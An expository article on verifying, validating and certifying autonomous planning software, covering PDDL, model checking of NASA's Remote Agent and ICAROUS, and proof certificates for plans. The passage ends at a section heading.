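# Verification and Validation of Autonomous Planning and Decision Software

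## What planning software is, and what it means to verify, validate and certify it

Planning and decision software chooses what a machine or program does next, such as the order in which a spacecraft takes its pictures, a robot's route through a building, when a car changes lanes, or the commands a software agent sends to a computer. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision. Such software has been in use for decades. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, describes a software package with an onboard planner that operated NASA's Earth Observing One satellite for over a dozen years, until 2017.

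Verification, validation and certification give people who rely on planning software reasons to trust it. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation checks that the specification, and the model behind it, fit the real task and the users' needs. Certification is a formal decision by an authority, or a party it recognises, that the evidence for a system meets a set standard.

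### The parts of a planning system

*Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) lists the components of a typical planning system: a domain model, a planning problem, a planner, a plan, an executive and a monitor. The plan takes effect in the environment around these components. A small delivery task shows how they fit together. A robot and a sample are in room A. The robot must carry the sample to room B, and the only route goes through room C. Its battery holds 10 units, and in the model each move between adjacent rooms uses 4.

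The domain model describes the possible states of this world and the actions available in it. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. In *PDDL*, the manual for that year's planning competition, Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) hoped that a common language would encourage experimental comparison of planners. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) describes the version from the 2002 competition, which handles quantities such as fuel and battery charge. The robot's domain model in PDDL2.1 is as follows:

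```
(define (domain courier)
  (:requirements :strips :fluents)
  (:predicates (robot-at ?r) (sample-at ?r) (door ?r1 ?r2)
               (holding-sample) (hand-empty))
  (:functions (battery))

  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?r)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (sample-at ?r) (hand-empty))
    :effect (and (holding-sample)
                 (not (sample-at ?r)) (not (hand-empty))))

  (:action move
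    :parameters (?from ?to)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (door ?from ?to)
                       (>= (battery) 4))
    :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))
                 (decrease (battery) 4)))

  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?r)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (holding-sample))
    :effect (and (sample-at ?r) (hand-empty)
                 (not (holding-sample)))))
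```

A name with a question mark is a variable that stands for a room. The action "move" applies when the robot is in the first room, a door leads from there to the second, and the battery holds at least 4 units. Afterwards the robot is in the second room and the battery holds 4 fewer units.

The planning problem specifies which rooms exist, the initial state, and the goal. PDDL separates the problem from the domain model so that one model can be used for many problems.

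```
(define (problem deliver)
  (:domain courier)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (robot-at a) (sample-at a) (hand-empty) (= (battery) 10)
         (door a c) (door c a) (door c b) (door b c))
  (:goal (sample-at b)))
```

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the initial state to the goal. For this problem it can return the plan "pick up, move A to C, move C to B, put down". The charge falls from 10 to 6 and then to 2, so both moves meet their precondition. An executive turns each step into motor commands and reacts when a step fails. A monitor compares the sensor readings with what the model predicts.

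Some systems use a policy instead of a plan. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps each observed state to an action, and the robot applies it at every step. An agent that runs on a language model can write out a plan first or pick one action at a time.

Any of these parts can contain errors. Modelling errors can make a domain model inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate. Shrinah and Eder explain that the planner may then find no plan, a plan that the machine cannot execute, or a plan that it can execute but with catastrophic results. The problem file can also contain errors, and because PDDL requires it to list every fact that holds at the start, one omission can make the problem unsolvable. In an example from Fox and Long, a truck in Rome has fuel for a single drive and must reach Paris. Without the line that makes Paris accessible from Rome, no plan exists.

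The planner is itself a complicated program. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick (2020), in *Proof-Carrying Plans*, point out that even well-understood planning algorithms can produce incorrect plans, and that nobody at that time had fully verified a mainstream planner. A plan that was valid when the planner returned it can be out of date before the robot finishes carrying it out. A policy offers no sequence of steps to inspect beforehand, and it may choose badly in states unlike those it was trained on. An executive usually runs several processes at once, and these can block each other. *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* (Pecheur, 2000) reports that this happened to two threads of NASA's Remote Agent in flight in 1999. A monitor may have too little sensor data to diagnose a fault. The environment can also change in ways the model leaves out, for example when doors stick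 or batteries age.

Verification work tends to follow the same divisions. Hill and colleagues distinguish between checking the domain model, the planning algorithm and the resulting plans. PDDL makes it easier to check these separately. Fox and Long follow McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice", which means that a domain model should describe how the world behaves and leave out hints about how to search for a plan. An engineer can therefore question details of the model, such as whether a move's cost should be 4, without reading the planner's code.

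### Verification, validation and certification

International standards define both verification and validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils its requirements. The two differ only in where the requirements come from. Verification covers "specified (system) requirements", as quoted in *Verification (glossary)* from SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers. Validation covers "the requirements for a specific intended use or application", as defined in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). In Pecheur's shorter version, verification checks whether the software "does things right" and validation checks whether it "does the right things".

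The robot's plan passes verification against the model because every action's preconditions hold when the action is due and the final state satisfies the goal. Suppose that the sample is heavy and a real move uses 6 units. After the first move 4 units remain, which is enough for the second move according to the model, but the robot stops two-thirds of the way from C to B. The verification was correct, but validation would have failed because the model's figure of 4 units per move is wrong for this robot. The goal can also be wrong. It requires only that the sample end up in room B, so a robot that tips the sample over on the way still meets the specification, even if the laboratory needs the sample upright.

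Where verification ends and validation begins depends on what counts as the specification. Pecheur treats any mechanised check as verification and reserves validation for human review against what people have in mind; other writers use the terms more loosely. Chien notes that formal specifications are themselves suspect and might need their own verification and validation. That regress has to end with someone's judgement about the task, which is better exercised early. NASA advises its engineers to keep asking throughout design, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?"

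Fisher and colleagues define certification as the determination by an independent body that a system complies with the relevant regulations, and they describe this assessment as legal rather than scientific. Regulators rely on standards, which are documents, usually written by a panel of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. A system can therefore pass its developers' own validation without being certified, and this seems to be common. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of developers, 78% of the 36 respondents to one question had verified and validated the correctness of their software. Based on 41 responses, only 24% of the systems had gone through certification. The samples are small, and the 24% may be too high, because the standards that respondents named included an internal one, and meeting an internal standard is not the same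 as being certified by an independent body.

A certificate covers only what its standard covers. Fisher and colleagues found in 2020 that most existing standards said little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty. A regulator could approve the delivery robot based on its arm's force and its battery's insulation even if its planner returns plans that fail. Guidance written for AI has been slow to be finalized. ISO/IEC (2025) listed a draft on verification and validation analysis of AI systems as referred back to committee in October 2025. Researchers often take on only one of the three tasks. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024), a road map from an IEEE technical committee, is deliberately limited to verification and leaves validation and certification to others.

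### Correctness, robustness and reliability

A planner can be correct in three senses. It is sound if every plan it returns is valid, meaning that each action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and the final state satisfies the goal. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. It is optimal if no valid plan scores better on the user's chosen measure than the one it returns.

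Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a planner that never returns a plan is sound. A planner that searched only plans of up to three actions would be sound for the delivery robot but would never find the four-step plan. Designers deliberately accept a milder form of this incompleteness. Pecheur explains that planning problems are so hard computationally that reasoning engines rely on heuristics (rules of thumb for the search), which can miss a solution that exists. A planner can also be complete without being optimal. Its plan might have the robot pick up the sample, put it down and pick it up again before setting off, which takes six actions instead of four. Whether that counts as a defect depends on the measure. Fox and Long let the modeller attach a metric to the problem, and if the metric is battery use, the six-step plan is as good as the four-step one because both use 8 units.

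The same words mean something slightly different for a verifier, the program that checks such properties. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds in the model, and complete if it eventually decides every question.

All of this is correctness relative to a model. Robustness is how well the required behaviour survives disturbances, faults and changed inputs, and a correct planner does not guarantee it. If a crate blocks the door from C to B and the executive can only repeat the blocked command, the robot will push at the crate until its battery is flat, although its plan was valid and even optimal.

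Reliability is how consistently a system behaves as required over repeated use in stated conditions. A system can be robust without being reliable, because NIST uses the ISO definition of robustness, the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, and that level may be low. A robot that delivers nine samples in ten on both wet and dry floors is robust in that sense. If its failures are independent, it completes ten deliveries in a row only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Engineers can make hardware more reliable by duplicating it, because parts wear out at different times. Pecheur warns that duplication does little for software, because programs fail almost entirely through design errors and an identical backup contains the same errors.

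### Why autonomy strains ordinary testing

Engineers usually verify software by running it in a test harness on a prepared series of inputs, called a scenario, and comparing its outputs with the ones they expect. Pecheur's report, which NASA published the year after Remote Agent's flight, is an early and clear explanation of why this method works badly for autonomous systems.

On a conventional spacecraft, he explains, the software consists mostly of fixed command sequences, and operators on Earth decide which to start. A tester can run each sequence in turn through the same channel the operators use. People still do the hard part, which is choosing how to respond to an odd situation. This arrangement is slow over interplanetary distances, since a signal takes up to 20 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so designers move the choice on board.

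An autonomous system closes its control loops internally, so testers have few places to attach a harness and find it difficult to steer the system into a chosen behaviour. There are also too many situations to write down, because the program implicitly defines a response to every possible combination of events, and that response can depend on the system's configuration and history. Thirty components, each either working or broken, already give about a billion combinations. Testing them all at one minute each would take about two thousand years, even without varying the goal or the timing. When several processes run at once, the same inputs can also lead to different executions, so a scenario that passed once may later fail only because the processor ran the threads in a different order.

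The delivery robot is small enough to avoid most of these problems. If it had forty rooms, a dozen samples and other robots in the corridor to deal with, its developers could no longer list all the situations it would meet or the action sequences it might choose. That is why they would want a planner, and also why a test suite, which is a list of cases, could not cover every situation and sequence.

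### Demonstrations and guarantees

A passed test demonstrates that a system succeeded in particular cases. A guarantee is a claim, supported by an argument, about every case within stated assumptions or about a bounded probability of failure. Logically, the two differ in their quantifier. Let R be the set of all runs the system can produce while the assumptions hold, and let φ be the specification.

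- Demonstration: some run in R satisfies φ, or ∃r ∈ R: r ⊨ φ.
- Guarantee: every run in R satisfies φ, or ∀r ∈ R: r ⊨ φ.
- Probabilistic guarantee: a run from R violates φ with probability at most ε.

A thousand successful runs establish the first statement a thousand times, but they establish the second only if they include everything in R. A single failed run within the assumptions refutes the second statement. This is why, as Chien remarks, testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove software free of them. Test results can support the third statement only if we also assume that the tests resemble the conditions of use.

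A guarantee that a system will stay within limits does not demonstrate that it can do a task, either. A robot that never moves satisfies the guarantee "the battery never runs flat between rooms", but it cannot do a task that requires visiting them. The two kinds of evidence therefore have to be collected separately, and having one is a poor indication of the other.

Every guarantee has three parts: a claim, the assumptions under which it holds, and a supporting argument. For the robot, the claim is that whenever the executive carries out the four-step plan, the sample ends up in room B and the charge never falls below zero. The assumptions are that the battery starts at 10, each move uses 4, the doors are open, the executive performs the steps in order, each step has its modelled effect, and nobody else touches the sample. The argument consists of checking four preconditions and calculating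 the remaining charge, 10 − 4 − 4 = 2.

The subtraction works for any cost up to 5, so the assumption "each move costs 4" can be relaxed to "each move costs at most 5", and the guarantee then covers more robots. The guarantee can also be probabilistic. If each of the four actions fails in at most 1% of attempts, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole plan fails in at most 4% of runs. Someone must then measure the failure rate of each action, and the guarantee is only as good as those measurements. For the robot with the heavy sample, whose moves cost 6, the argument is still valid, but the guarantee does not apply because an assumption is false. Pecheur writes that every verification result likewise depends on the hypothesis that the verified model reflects the actual design.

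## Model checking and the Remote Agent deadlock

The delivery robot's plan allows only one order of events, so a single subtraction was enough to guarantee its battery charge. Most planning software allows far too many orders to check by hand, and model checking automates the work. A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a model and checks whether a property holds in all of them, or along every path through them. Pecheur contrasts this with theorem proving, which can handle more general designs but needs an expert to guide each proof. A model checker runs without help once someone has written the model and the property, although writing the model can take far longer than checking it.

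### How a model checker works

The model is a finite transition system with a set of states, one or more initial states, and a relation that specifies which states can follow which. A run is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and obeys the relation. If several states can follow the same one, the model has several runs.

Engineers often write the properties in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, define the two main ones roughly as follows:

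- □φ, "always φ": φ holds in the current state and in every later state.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ": φ holds in the current state or in some later state.

The operators can be combined. The formula □(request → ◇answer) means that an answer eventually follows every request.

Suppose the delivery robot has no planner and may take any action whose preconditions hold. In the initial state it can pick up the sample or move to room C without it. The checker records the two resulting states, works out what can follow each, and skips any state it has already recorded. It finishes after 12 states, because two moves reduce the charge to 2 units and a third move is then impossible. The charge is never below 2, so □(battery ≥ 0) holds.

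Now suppose a modeller raises the charge used by a move to 6 units but forgets to change the precondition, which still requires only 4. The search reaches a state with a charge of −2, and the checker prints the path that led there, a move from A to C followed by a move from C to B. This path, called an error trace or counterexample, shows an engineer how the failure happens, which a pass-or-fail result would not.

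The property ◇(sample at B) fails even in the correct model, because the robot could keep picking up the sample and putting it down in room A forever. This failure is not visible in any single state, so the checker has to look for a loop. The model checker SPIN, which Gerard Holzmann designed at Bell Laboratories, does this by turning the negation of the property into a small automaton that accepts only violating runs. It then explores the automaton and the model together. If the automaton accepts no run of the model, the property holds.

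Humphrey and Muñoz point out that an error trace may result from a mistake in the property or the model rather than in the software. If the checker runs out of memory before it finds a violation or finishes the search, the result is inconclusive.

Model checkers commonly run out of memory because the number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of processes, a problem known as state explosion. Ten processes with ten states each have up to 10¹⁰ joint states, because any state of one process can in principle occur with any state of the others. At a million states per second, a checker would need almost three hours to explore them all. With fifteen such processes, it would need more than thirty years.

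Several techniques reduce state explosion. When steps in two processes do not affect each other, their order makes no difference, so partial-order reduction lets the checker skip the redundant orders. Symbolic model checkers handle whole sets of states at once by storing the logical conditions that the states satisfy. Pecheur writes that they can deal with much larger systems, but that their data structures also grow exponentially in the worst case. Engineers can also leave details out of the model, which is called abstraction.

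### What SPIN found in 1997

Remote Agent was an autonomous spacecraft controller from NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Operators gave it goals instead of detailed command sequences. It combined a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program called Livingstone, which identified faults and suggested recoveries. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how a group at Ames used the model checker SPIN to check part of the executive in April and May 1997, two years before the software flew.

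The executive ran many tasks at once, and one task might need the camera on while another needed it off. Each task therefore had to lock a condition such as "camera on" before bringing it about. A lock table recorded the locks, and a database recorded which conditions held on the spacecraft. If a locked condition stopped holding, the executive had to interrupt every task that relied on it. A background process, the daemon, compared the table with the database whenever either changed, and slept the rest of the time.

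The group reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of PROMELA, SPIN's modelling language. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and included only a few tasks and conditions. Modelling took about 12 person-weeks, and verification took about one more week. SPIN ran for between half a second and 20 seconds per model and typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

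The group checked whether every task releases all its locks before it ends, and whether all tasks that depend on a locked condition eventually stop if that condition breaks. In temporal logic, the second property has the form □(condition broken → ◇tasks informed).

The verification attempt uncovered five errors in the Lisp code. Four were concurrency errors, which arise when processes interleave in ways the programmer did not expect, and the fifth merely made some code run twice. In one of the concurrency errors, the daemon could interrupt a task just before it released a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected everything except the release against such interruptions.

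Another error was in the daemon. An event counter went up by one at each change, so that the daemon could notice changes that happened while it was awake. In simplified form, its code was:

```
repeat forever:
    check the lock table and repair any inconsistency
    if the event counter equals the last value seen:
        sleep until the next signal
    otherwise:
        last value seen := event counter
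```

SPIN's error trace showed how this code can lose a wake-up signal:

1. The daemon checks the lock table and finds it consistent.
2. It compares the event counter with the last value seen. The two are equal, so its next step will be to sleep.
3. Before it takes that step, a locked condition breaks. The counter goes up and a signal goes out, but the signal has no effect because the daemon is not yet waiting for it.
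4. The daemon goes to sleep.

Unless something else changes later, the daemon never wakes, and the tasks carry on as if the condition still held. The group proposed putting the comparison and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler cannot interrupt to run another process. Any change then happens either before the comparison, so the daemon reads the new count, or after the daemon has gone to sleep, so the signal wakes it.

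Havelund and colleagues report that the Remote Agent programmers thought these errors would probably have gone unnoticed without the model checker.

### Testing and the flight

The official qualification of Remote Agent relied on conventional testing. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that realistic testbeds were scarce and slow. The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. They therefore ran most of the unusual scenarios on less realistic simulators and kept the most realistic equipment mainly for expected scenarios.

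Havelund and colleagues write that testing on the simulators found 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months. Nayak and colleagues, who belonged to the Remote Agent team, report over 800 in six months. Neither paper explains the difference, and the counts may cover different things. By either count, testing found many more bugs than SPIN, but SPIN was used to check a small part of the program for a kind of error that tests rarely trigger.

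Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. Telemetry confirmed this at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. Around 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that the software had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The executive was stuck, although the spacecraft was healthy. The team collected what information they could and stopped the experiment, with about 70% of its objectives achieved.

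By late that afternoon they had found the cause. Two threads in the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. One of them had checked its event counter, found no change, and gone to sleep just after the event arrived. This was the same error as the daemon's, in another part of the executive. The consequences were worse here because the other thread could not produce another event until the sleeping thread sent it a signal.

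The deadlock had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. According to Nayak and colleagues, the same race between the two threads had occurred thousands of times on the ground without causing a deadlock. Repeating a scenario may never produce the one order of thread execution that causes the deadlock, whereas a model checker deliberately tries the possible orders.

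The team quickly wrote a patch. Overnight they designed a new six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested it together with the patch. The managers of Deep Space 1 accepted the scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. The ground tests also suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours.

The project had been making similar decisions for months. Every fix changed a system that had already been through several rounds of tests, and the team had less and less time to repeat those tests. A change control board rejected 18 of the 66 changes developers requested, including 6 of the last 10. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and avoid the conditions that triggered it.

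So the software flew again on Friday with the bug still in the code, and the team had a contingency procedure ready in case the deadlock recurred. It did not, and the experiment achieved its remaining objectives, as JPL reported in its press release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

### The "clean room" analysis

That same Friday, the verification group at Ames received the executive's source code. The Remote Agent team did not tell the group where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group gave themselves the weekend to search for it.

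Some team members read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines, which they gave to colleagues without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the colleagues had written a small model in Java. Java PathFinder translated the model into PROMELA, and SPIN found a deadlock, which turned out to be the one that had occurred in flight.

The group had built Java PathFinder because translating Lisp into PROMELA by hand had taken so much time in 1997. The abstraction for the new model took only about two hours, although it covered a much smaller piece of code. The group also knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and several of them recognised the pattern from 1997. People therefore found the suspicious code, and the model checker confirmed their suspicion. The experiment is better evidence that a model checker can answer a specific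 question quickly than that it would have found this bug in the whole executive unaided.

To keep the number of states small, the Java model let the event counter run only from 0 to 2 before starting again at 0. This can distort the program's behaviour, because after three events the counter returns to its old value and the model behaves as if nothing had happened. The group later used a tool that simplifies Java programs more safely by replacing the counters with yes-or-no variables, such as whether the thread's number equals the event's number. When an event arrives, a "yes" becomes a "no". If the value was already "no", the tool may not be able to determine the new value, and the checker then tries both.

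The simplified program is an over-approximation, which means it has every behaviour of the original Java program and possibly others. A property that holds in every run of the simplified program therefore also holds in every run of the Java program. This does not guarantee that the property holds in the flight software, because the Java program is a hand translation from Lisp.

### How far the Remote Agent results reach

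The case is strong evidence that model checking can find serious errors that extensive testing misses. All the errors that SPIN found in the 1997 model were also in the Lisp code, so the simplifications produced no false alarms.

The simplifications could have concealed errors, however, because the group made most of them informally, without proving that the model kept every error in the original program. The check's guarantee therefore covered only the model, and extending it to the spacecraft relied on an unproven assumption. A property that held in the model could still fail in the Lisp program, or with more tasks than the model included.

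The group did not check the code that later failed, because the programmers wrote it after the 1997 study had ended. Havelund and colleagues add that they were evaluating the technique and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. The error pattern appeared in the new code even though it was already known.

The study also left out the planner. The Remote Agent team tested it on about 200 variations of the initial state and goals, chosen so that every pair of parameter values occurred in at least one test. The tests were effective, but new problems kept appearing in 1999. In most cases, the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in the time available. The testers had assumed, for example, that the spacecraft would need at most 20 minutes to turn, while some real turns took over an hour. They had also chosen the tests without considering the structure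 of the domain model, so they missed some of the hardest combinations.

Before the flight, the team worked out by hand 25 moments in the planned two-day scenario when the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests revealed two more bugs. The team concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan at only about 0.5% of possible start times, and prepared a procedure for that case.

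### Model checking aircraft software

NASA researchers have since used SPIN on ICAROUS, prototype NASA software that keeps unmanned aircraft away from other traffic and out of restricted areas. ICAROUS includes formally verified algorithms for both, but it must also decide which of its modules should act at each moment. The part that should have started the flight plan after take-off did not start by itself, and the developers had added code to start it manually.

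To find out why, Humphrey and Muñoz modelled ICAROUS's decision and guidance modules and the simulator that runs them. SPIN found that the model got stuck in a loop after take-off, because the flight plan could start only when a status variable was set to FLIGHT, and nothing set it to that value. After they corrected this, the software set the flight plan repeatedly, violating the property that it do so exactly once. After the next correction, the landing routine interrupted the flight-plan routine before it could finish properly. The fourth version of the model satisfied the properties they wanted.

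They then made the same changes in an experimental version of the code, which passed 43 of 44 integration tests. The remaining test involves the Traffic Monitor, a module they had left out of the model. As with Remote Agent, finding no errors in the model did not show how the whole program would behave.

Even this small model led to state explosion. SPIN confirmed that the aircraft reaches waypoint 4 and later waypoint 5, but it could not finish checking a longer formula that covered all the waypoints. The model also has only one process, whereas the version of ICAROUS for real flights runs its modules as concurrent threads. Different interleavings of those threads sometimes make integration tests fail. SPIN is designed for this kind of problem, but Humphrey and Muñoz left checking the threads for future work.

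### Checking agent programs directly

For both Remote Agent and ICAROUS, someone had to write a model by hand. A program model checker avoids this by exploring the executable program itself. Java PathFinder later became such a tool, and it now runs a Java program in a special virtual machine that can return to earlier points in the execution and try the alternatives.

Agent Java PathFinder, or AJPF, extends it to belief-desire-intention programs. In these, a programmer describes an agent's decisions in terms of what it believes, what its goals are and what it has committed itself to doing. These are data structures in the program, so a model checker can inspect them. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, give this example of a property:

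□◇ B_a reached(destination)

Here B_a means "agent a believes". The formula requires that, from every point in every run, agent a eventually believes it has reached its destination.

The result applies to the program that will actually run, so it is more useful to a certification authority than a result about an idealised model. However, checking is slow and can take minutes, hours or, in extreme cases, days. Most of that time goes into building the graph of states, so Dennis and colleagues let AJPF build the graph once and export it to SPIN, or to PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. An authority might then have to approve two tools.

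Researchers still design robots around this kind of checking. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) uses a belief-desire-intention agent as the executive, partly because AJPF can check the agent's decisions before deployment, without slowing the robot down. The paper also suggests translating the formulas into ordinary language so that people without training in formal methods can judge whether the formulas match the requirements.

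A property about beliefs can hold even when the beliefs are false. A robot that stops in the wrong room and believes it has arrived still satisfies the example above. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) faced this limit with an inspection robot for nuclear sites. They required the robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a small separate agent is used only to stop it.

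The researchers used AJPF to verify the agent's decisions and Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, to check how the agent connects to the rest of the robot. They tested the complete system in simulation and in a laboratory. Their proofs do not cover sensor data processing, the software that carries messages between components, or the safety of the robot as a whole. If the laser scanner misses a thin cable, the agent receives no warning and the robot keeps moving, but this does not violate the property proved with AJPF.

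## Checking plans and the planners that produce them

Model checking takes a lot of computation because the checker has to follow every run of a model. A plan fixes a single run in advance, so checking it takes much less. The check establishes only that this plan is valid. Verifying the planner itself is harder, because it involves every plan the planner could return and also the cases in which it returns none.

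### How a plan validator works

A plan validator is a program that takes a domain model, a problem and a plan, and decides whether the plan is valid. If the actions happen one after another, the algorithm is short:

```
state := initial state
for each action in the plan:
    if any precondition of the action is false in state:
        reject the plan
    state := state after the action's effects
if the goal holds in state:
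    accept the plan
otherwise:
    reject the plan
```

For the delivery robot's plan, the validator goes through these steps:

| Action | Preconditions to test | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | none | 10 |
| pick up the sample in A | robot and sample in A, hand empty | 10 |
| move from A to C | robot in A, door from A to C, battery at least 4 | 6 |
| move from C to B | robot in C, door from C to B, battery at least 4 | 2 |
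| put down the sample in B | robot in B, holding the sample | 2 |

All the preconditions hold and the sample ends up in room B, so the validator accepts the plan. If the plan left out the first action, the validator would reject it at the last action, because the robot would have nothing to put down. If the plan sent the robot back to C after the delivery, the validator would reject it at that third move, which needs 4 units when only 2 remain.

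The validator checks each action once, while the planner may have to search a number of states that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A plan's validity also does not depend on how the plan was found. If a correct validator accepts a plan, the plan reaches the goal in the model, even if the planner has bugs or chose actions at random. Engineers can therefore use plans from a planner they do not trust and concentrate their scrutiny on the much smaller validator.

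In computer science, a certificate is data that lets a simple program confirm another program's answer. It is unrelated to certification by an authority. A plan is itself a certificate that the goal is reachable, but only according to the model. The validator would also accept the plan for the robot with the heavy sample, because it takes the figure of 4 units per move from the same faulty domain model as the planner.

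### Checking the validator

Most planning competitions have used VAL, a validator developed by Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox. It is written in C++ and handles much more than the simple plans above. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) argue in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* that VAL's complexity partly defeats its purpose, since a validator should be easy to inspect.

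Much of the complexity comes from temporal planning, in which actions take time and can overlap. Suppose the move from C to B takes 20 seconds and the door has to stay open throughout. The validator must check that no other action closes the door during the move. To do this, it splits each action into a start event and an end event and sorts all the events by time. Between each pair of neighbouring times, it inserts a test of the conditions that the running actions need. It then processes this list much as the simple algorithm does. It also rejects the plan if two events at the same instant interfere, for example because one changes a fact that the other requires.

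Abdulaziz and Koller wrote a validator of this kind and proved that it accepts exactly the valid plans. They used Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover in which a small kernel checks every step of a proof, so a bug elsewhere in the tool cannot make it accept a false theorem. They started from a short abstract definition of a valid plan and refined it in stages into an executable program, with a proof for each stage. Their validator extends one for non-temporal plans that Abdulaziz and Lammich verified in 2018.

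The new verified validator was tested against VAL on plans that two temporal planners had produced for domains from the 2014 planning competition. The two validators agreed on every plan. The verified one was slower but never took more than a second. The agreement is also some evidence that VAL is correct, although working planners produce few invalid plans that a validator could wrongly accept. VAL requires the user to set a minimum time gap between interfering actions and can reject a valid plan if the gap is too large. The verified validator needs no such setting because it calculates with exact fractions.

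The proof does not cover the parser, which reads the PDDL files. If the parser misread a file, the validator would check the wrong problem. Abdulaziz and Koller kept the parser short so that people can inspect it. People also have to read the definition of a valid plan and agree with it, because the proof shows only that the program matches the definition.

Hill and colleagues check a plan by translating it into a function in Agda, a programming language whose type checker also checks proofs. The function's type specifies the initial state and the goal, so an invalid plan fails type checking. They can then extract the function as an executable program, with a proof that the plan is correct in the model.

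### Proving that no plan exists, or no cheaper one

A validator checks plans, so it cannot check a planner's claim that no plan exists. If a planner reports that the robot cannot deliver the sample, the laboratory may cancel an experiment because of that report. A validator also cannot confirm that a plan is optimal, since that is a claim about all the other plans. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, point out that tools like VAL routinely confirm that plans are valid, while certificates of optimality are still at an early stage of development. By contrast, competitions for solvers of logical formulas require a certificate when a solver declares a formula unsatisfiable.

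The most direct certificate of unsolvability is a list of states. A checker confirms that the initial state is on the list, that no action leads from a listed state to an unlisted one, and that no listed state satisfies the goal. Such a list is usually far too long, so practical certificates describe a set of states by a formula. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced such certificates for planning in 2017. These certificates and later versions cover very different planning algorithms.

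No format can keep these certificates short for every task unless NP equals PSPACE. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, one whose length and checking time grow only polynomially with the size of the question. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Whether a classical planning task has a plan is one of the hardest questions in PSPACE, meaning that every other question in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into it.

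Deciding whether no plan exists is just as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a program that answers either question also answers the other if we swap its outputs. If every unsolvable task had a short certificate, the problem of deciding whether no plan exists would be in NP, and so would everything else in PSPACE. NP would then equal PSPACE, which hardly any complexity theorist expects.

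Plans, like certificates of unsolvability, can be very long. The shortest plan for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 40 discs has 2⁴⁰ − 1 moves, or about a trillion. In practice most plans are short, but a certificate of unsolvability usually stays short only if someone has designed its format carefully.

#### A lower bound for the delivery robot

Dold and colleagues devised certificates that no plan costs less than some bound. In the delivery robot example, a plan's cost is the battery charge it uses, and the claim is that no plan costs less than the four-step plan, which costs 8 units. One invariant, a property that is supposed to hold at every point of every run, is that the robot has used at least 4 units if the sample is in room C, on the floor or in the robot's hand, and at least 8 if the sample is in room B.

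Three facts then prove the claim:

- **The invariant holds at the start.** The sample is in A, so the invariant requires nothing.
- **Every action preserves it.** The sample changes rooms only when the robot carries it, and each move costs 4. Carrying it from A to C raises the cost to at least 4. Carrying it from C to B raises a cost of at least 4 to at least 8.
- **In every goal state, it implies a cost of at least 8.** The goal is to have the sample in B.

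A complete certificate would also include the condition that the robot is in only one room at a time. The invariant is an over-approximation. It allows combinations that never occur, such as a sample in C after 5 units, but the bound it proves holds for every run of the model. It also proves that a robot starting with 7 units cannot deliver the sample.

Dold and colleagues write such invariants as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities with whole-number coefficients and variables that are either 0 or 1. Let x be 1 if the sample is in room B, and let c₀ to c₃ be the binary digits of the cost. The second half of the invariant is then

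c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ + 8c₃ ≥ 8x.

A proof derives new inequalities from old ones by simple rules, such as adding two of them or dividing one by a whole number and rounding up. VeriPB, an existing proof checker, can check each step without any built-in support for planning. A plan validator confirms the plan and its cost, and a second program then confirms that the certificate proves a lower bound equal to that cost.

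#### Certificates from A*

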